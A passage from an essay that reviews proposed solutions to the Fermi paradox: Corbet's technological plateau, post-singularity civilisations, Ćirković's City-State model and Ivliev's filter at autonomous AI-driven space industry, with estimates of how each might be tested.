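Wong and Bartlett say there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis beyond the patterns it starts from. Researchers could test part of it on Earth by measuring whether worldwide output follows the same law as a city's. Astronomers might see civilisations approaching burnout, which would be changing their planets faster than any others. Civilisations that had awakened might look like undisturbed nature.

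### A modest limit for everyone

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that the means for civilisations to go further don't exist, whereas in the proposals so far they have the means but something stops them. He prefers the least remarkable explanation that is physically possible, a principle he calls "radical mundanity". On this view, technology levels off somewhat above ours, with no faster-than-light travel and no Dyson spheres (swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light). He writes that a technological singularity may never occur and that, if it does, it will affect the virtual world much more than the physical one.

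Corbet's evidence is that computer chips are improving more slowly, that papers and patents have become less disruptive, and that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. None of this shows a permanent limit. Energy use can fall because machines become more efficient, and AI software has kept improving quickly despite the slowdown in chips. He also wrote that AI systems appeared far from general intelligence, a claim that more people would dispute now than in 2025.

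But Corbet's idea has the clear advantage that a limit from physics would apply to every civilisation, whatever its biology or politics, so Corbet doesn't have to assume that millions of independent societies all make the same mistake or the same wise choice. In Müller's terms, the singularity would then be practically impossible, and therefore not contingent.

The advantage doesn't extend to slow probes. Corbet accepts that near-future technology might reach the closest stars, so he needs another reason why nobody has filled the Galaxy. He suggests that civilisations get bored and fear that self-copying probes might turn dangerous, so after meeting perhaps a hundred others at much the same level, they decide another isn't worth the risk. He supposes that the Galaxy contains about 100,000 civilisations, a number chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" as the logarithmic midpoint between one and the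 number of stars. At a thousandth of the speed of light, probes would meet the first hundred in about 1.85 million years and then stop, some 1,800 light years from home.

Each civilisation would therefore explore only about 0.1% of the Galaxy. But 100,000 such civilisations would together cover the Galaxy a hundred times over, so probes should have come here. Corbet partly avoids this problem, because explorers and the civilisations they met would know about each other, and later civilisations would have less reason to set out. Civilisations might also pick up their neighbours' radio signals first and never launch probes. He admits this is the weakest part of his argument.

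Corbet's proposal is the easiest of these to test. He cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect stray transmissions from a planet like Earth up to 650 light years away. In his model of the Galaxy, about ten civilisations should be within that range. If they all leaked as much radio as we do and astronomers searched every star, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 40,000. With 10,000 civilisations in the Galaxy, that chance would be about a third. Civilisations may leak less as they advance, though, so silence would be slightly weaker evidence against his proposal than these figures imply. Finding a Dyson sphere, a powerful beacon or an alien object in the Solar System would refute it.

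Present searches can't even distinguish Corbet's account from Garrett's. If the Galaxy gains one civilisation a century, as Garrett assumes, 100,000 can exist at once only if they last ten million years on average. Garrett puts their lifetime at a century or two, and the lack of signals fits both figures.

### Life after a singularity, out of sight

In *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology and SETI?*, Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) take the opposite view to Corbet. They define a singularity as computers overtaking the human brain. They think one now seems inevitable, and that older civilisations may have passed theirs long ago. Life after a singularity would probably be electronic. It might communicate by means such as quantum entanglement, a link between the states of separate particles, and we might be unable to detect it.

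Entanglement is a poor example, because it can't carry a message unless the users also send an ordinary signal. Even if they had a better way to communicate privately, machines that thought on a large scale would give off heat, and machines that spread would occupy places. Gale and colleagues explain why we have overheard nobody, but leave open the harder question of why nobody has arrived.

Panov (2020), in *Singularity of Evolution and Post-singular Development in the Big History Perspective*, assumes that civilisations are common and asks what they would have to be like for us not to see them. The answer may help astronomers decide where to point a telescope, but it can't count as evidence that such civilisations exist, since the question assumes they do.

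In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests why advanced civilisations might stay small by contrasting two models. The "Empire-State" spreads from star to star and uses ever more resources. The "City-State" meets hard limits to growth, accepts some of them willingly, and works on doing everything better, above all computation. Such a civilisation might cross the threshold of an intelligence explosion and become far more capable without leaving its own neighbourhood.

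*Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* supports the comparison with evidence from history, which has had no more than about two dozen empires but countless city-states, many with longer traditions. It also calls the analogy "a doubtful proposition", and I agree, because city-states and empires existed side by side and astronomers would need to see only one empire. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) adds a different reason to stay small, from Haqq-Misra and Baum, who argued that rapid expansion between the stars may be unsustainable. This would make large empires rare, though slow, sustainable growth could still spread a civilisation far in a billion years.

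Whether astronomers could find a City-State depends on how much power it uses. One that captured most of its star's light would glow in the infrared. Corbet mentions two recent searches for this glow, which found 54 and seven candidates, but another astronomer has questioned them. Such searches would miss a City-State that ran on a thousandth of the light, and it is unclear from the proposal which to expect.

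### A filter at self-extending industry

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a June preprint, the independent researcher Ivliev (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect every civilisation to refrain from expanding. He was partly answering Sergey Popov, who had suggested a month earlier that rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire built for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about empires but thinks some civilisations would still want an archive near another star, to preserve something if their planet suffered a war, an asteroid strike or a failure of its AI.

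Sending backup probes would take little energy. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth would receive in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for every star within about 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

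Ivliev writes the condition for sending probes as

$$pV > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe at home over some long period, $V$ is the value of what it would destroy and $c$ is the cost of the programme. This leaves out the chance that a probe would actually preserve what was lost. If a civilisation thought that chance was one in a billion, or feared what its probes might become, it could reasonably keep them at home. But he needs only a few civilisations to decide otherwise, which is a much weaker assumption than Popov's.

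Ivliev concludes that the filter comes before a stage he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, when AI systems can build, repair and extend industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. This is close to Roden's disconnection, since both are about independence from the makers. Ivliev guesses that people are 50 to 200 years away from it. An intelligence explosion on a planet's surface would not be enough, so a civilisation might have a singularity and still fail to reach this stage. I doubt the gap would last long, though, because a superintelligence should be good at designing such an industry. If so, the filter has to act before the intelligence explosion or very soon after it.

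After that stage, Ivliev expects expansion to be quiet, with small probes that hibernate, rarely transmit and leave inhabited worlds alone. Astronomers should therefore search the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits in the Solar System for small, inactive objects. Finding one would show that a civilisation had passed the filter. If a thorough search found none, that would favour his view that no civilisation nearby has passed it, though he admits that very quiet expansion may be hard to distinguish from no expansion.

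### Dead or only quiet

With a radio telescope, we couldn't tell a crossing that nobody survived from one that merely ended the age of radio. Several of these proposals therefore come close to being "Empirically Equivalent Hypotheses about the Universe", the subtitle of Centauri Dreams' *The Rest is Silence* (2025). The $L$ in Garrett's calculation is the time for which a civilisation transmits. If, after 150 years, it switched to technology that we couldn't detect and then flourished for a billion years, the equation would give the same one or two civilisations. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) gives faster technical progress as a reason why the detection window is so narrow.

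Other evidence might distinguish them. Wong and Bartlett list industrial changes to a planet's atmosphere among the signs astronomers could look for. If astronomers found a planet with slowly decaying industrial gases and no radio signals, they could infer that its industry had stopped, but not whether its inhabitants had died out, changed how they lived or moved their factories into space.
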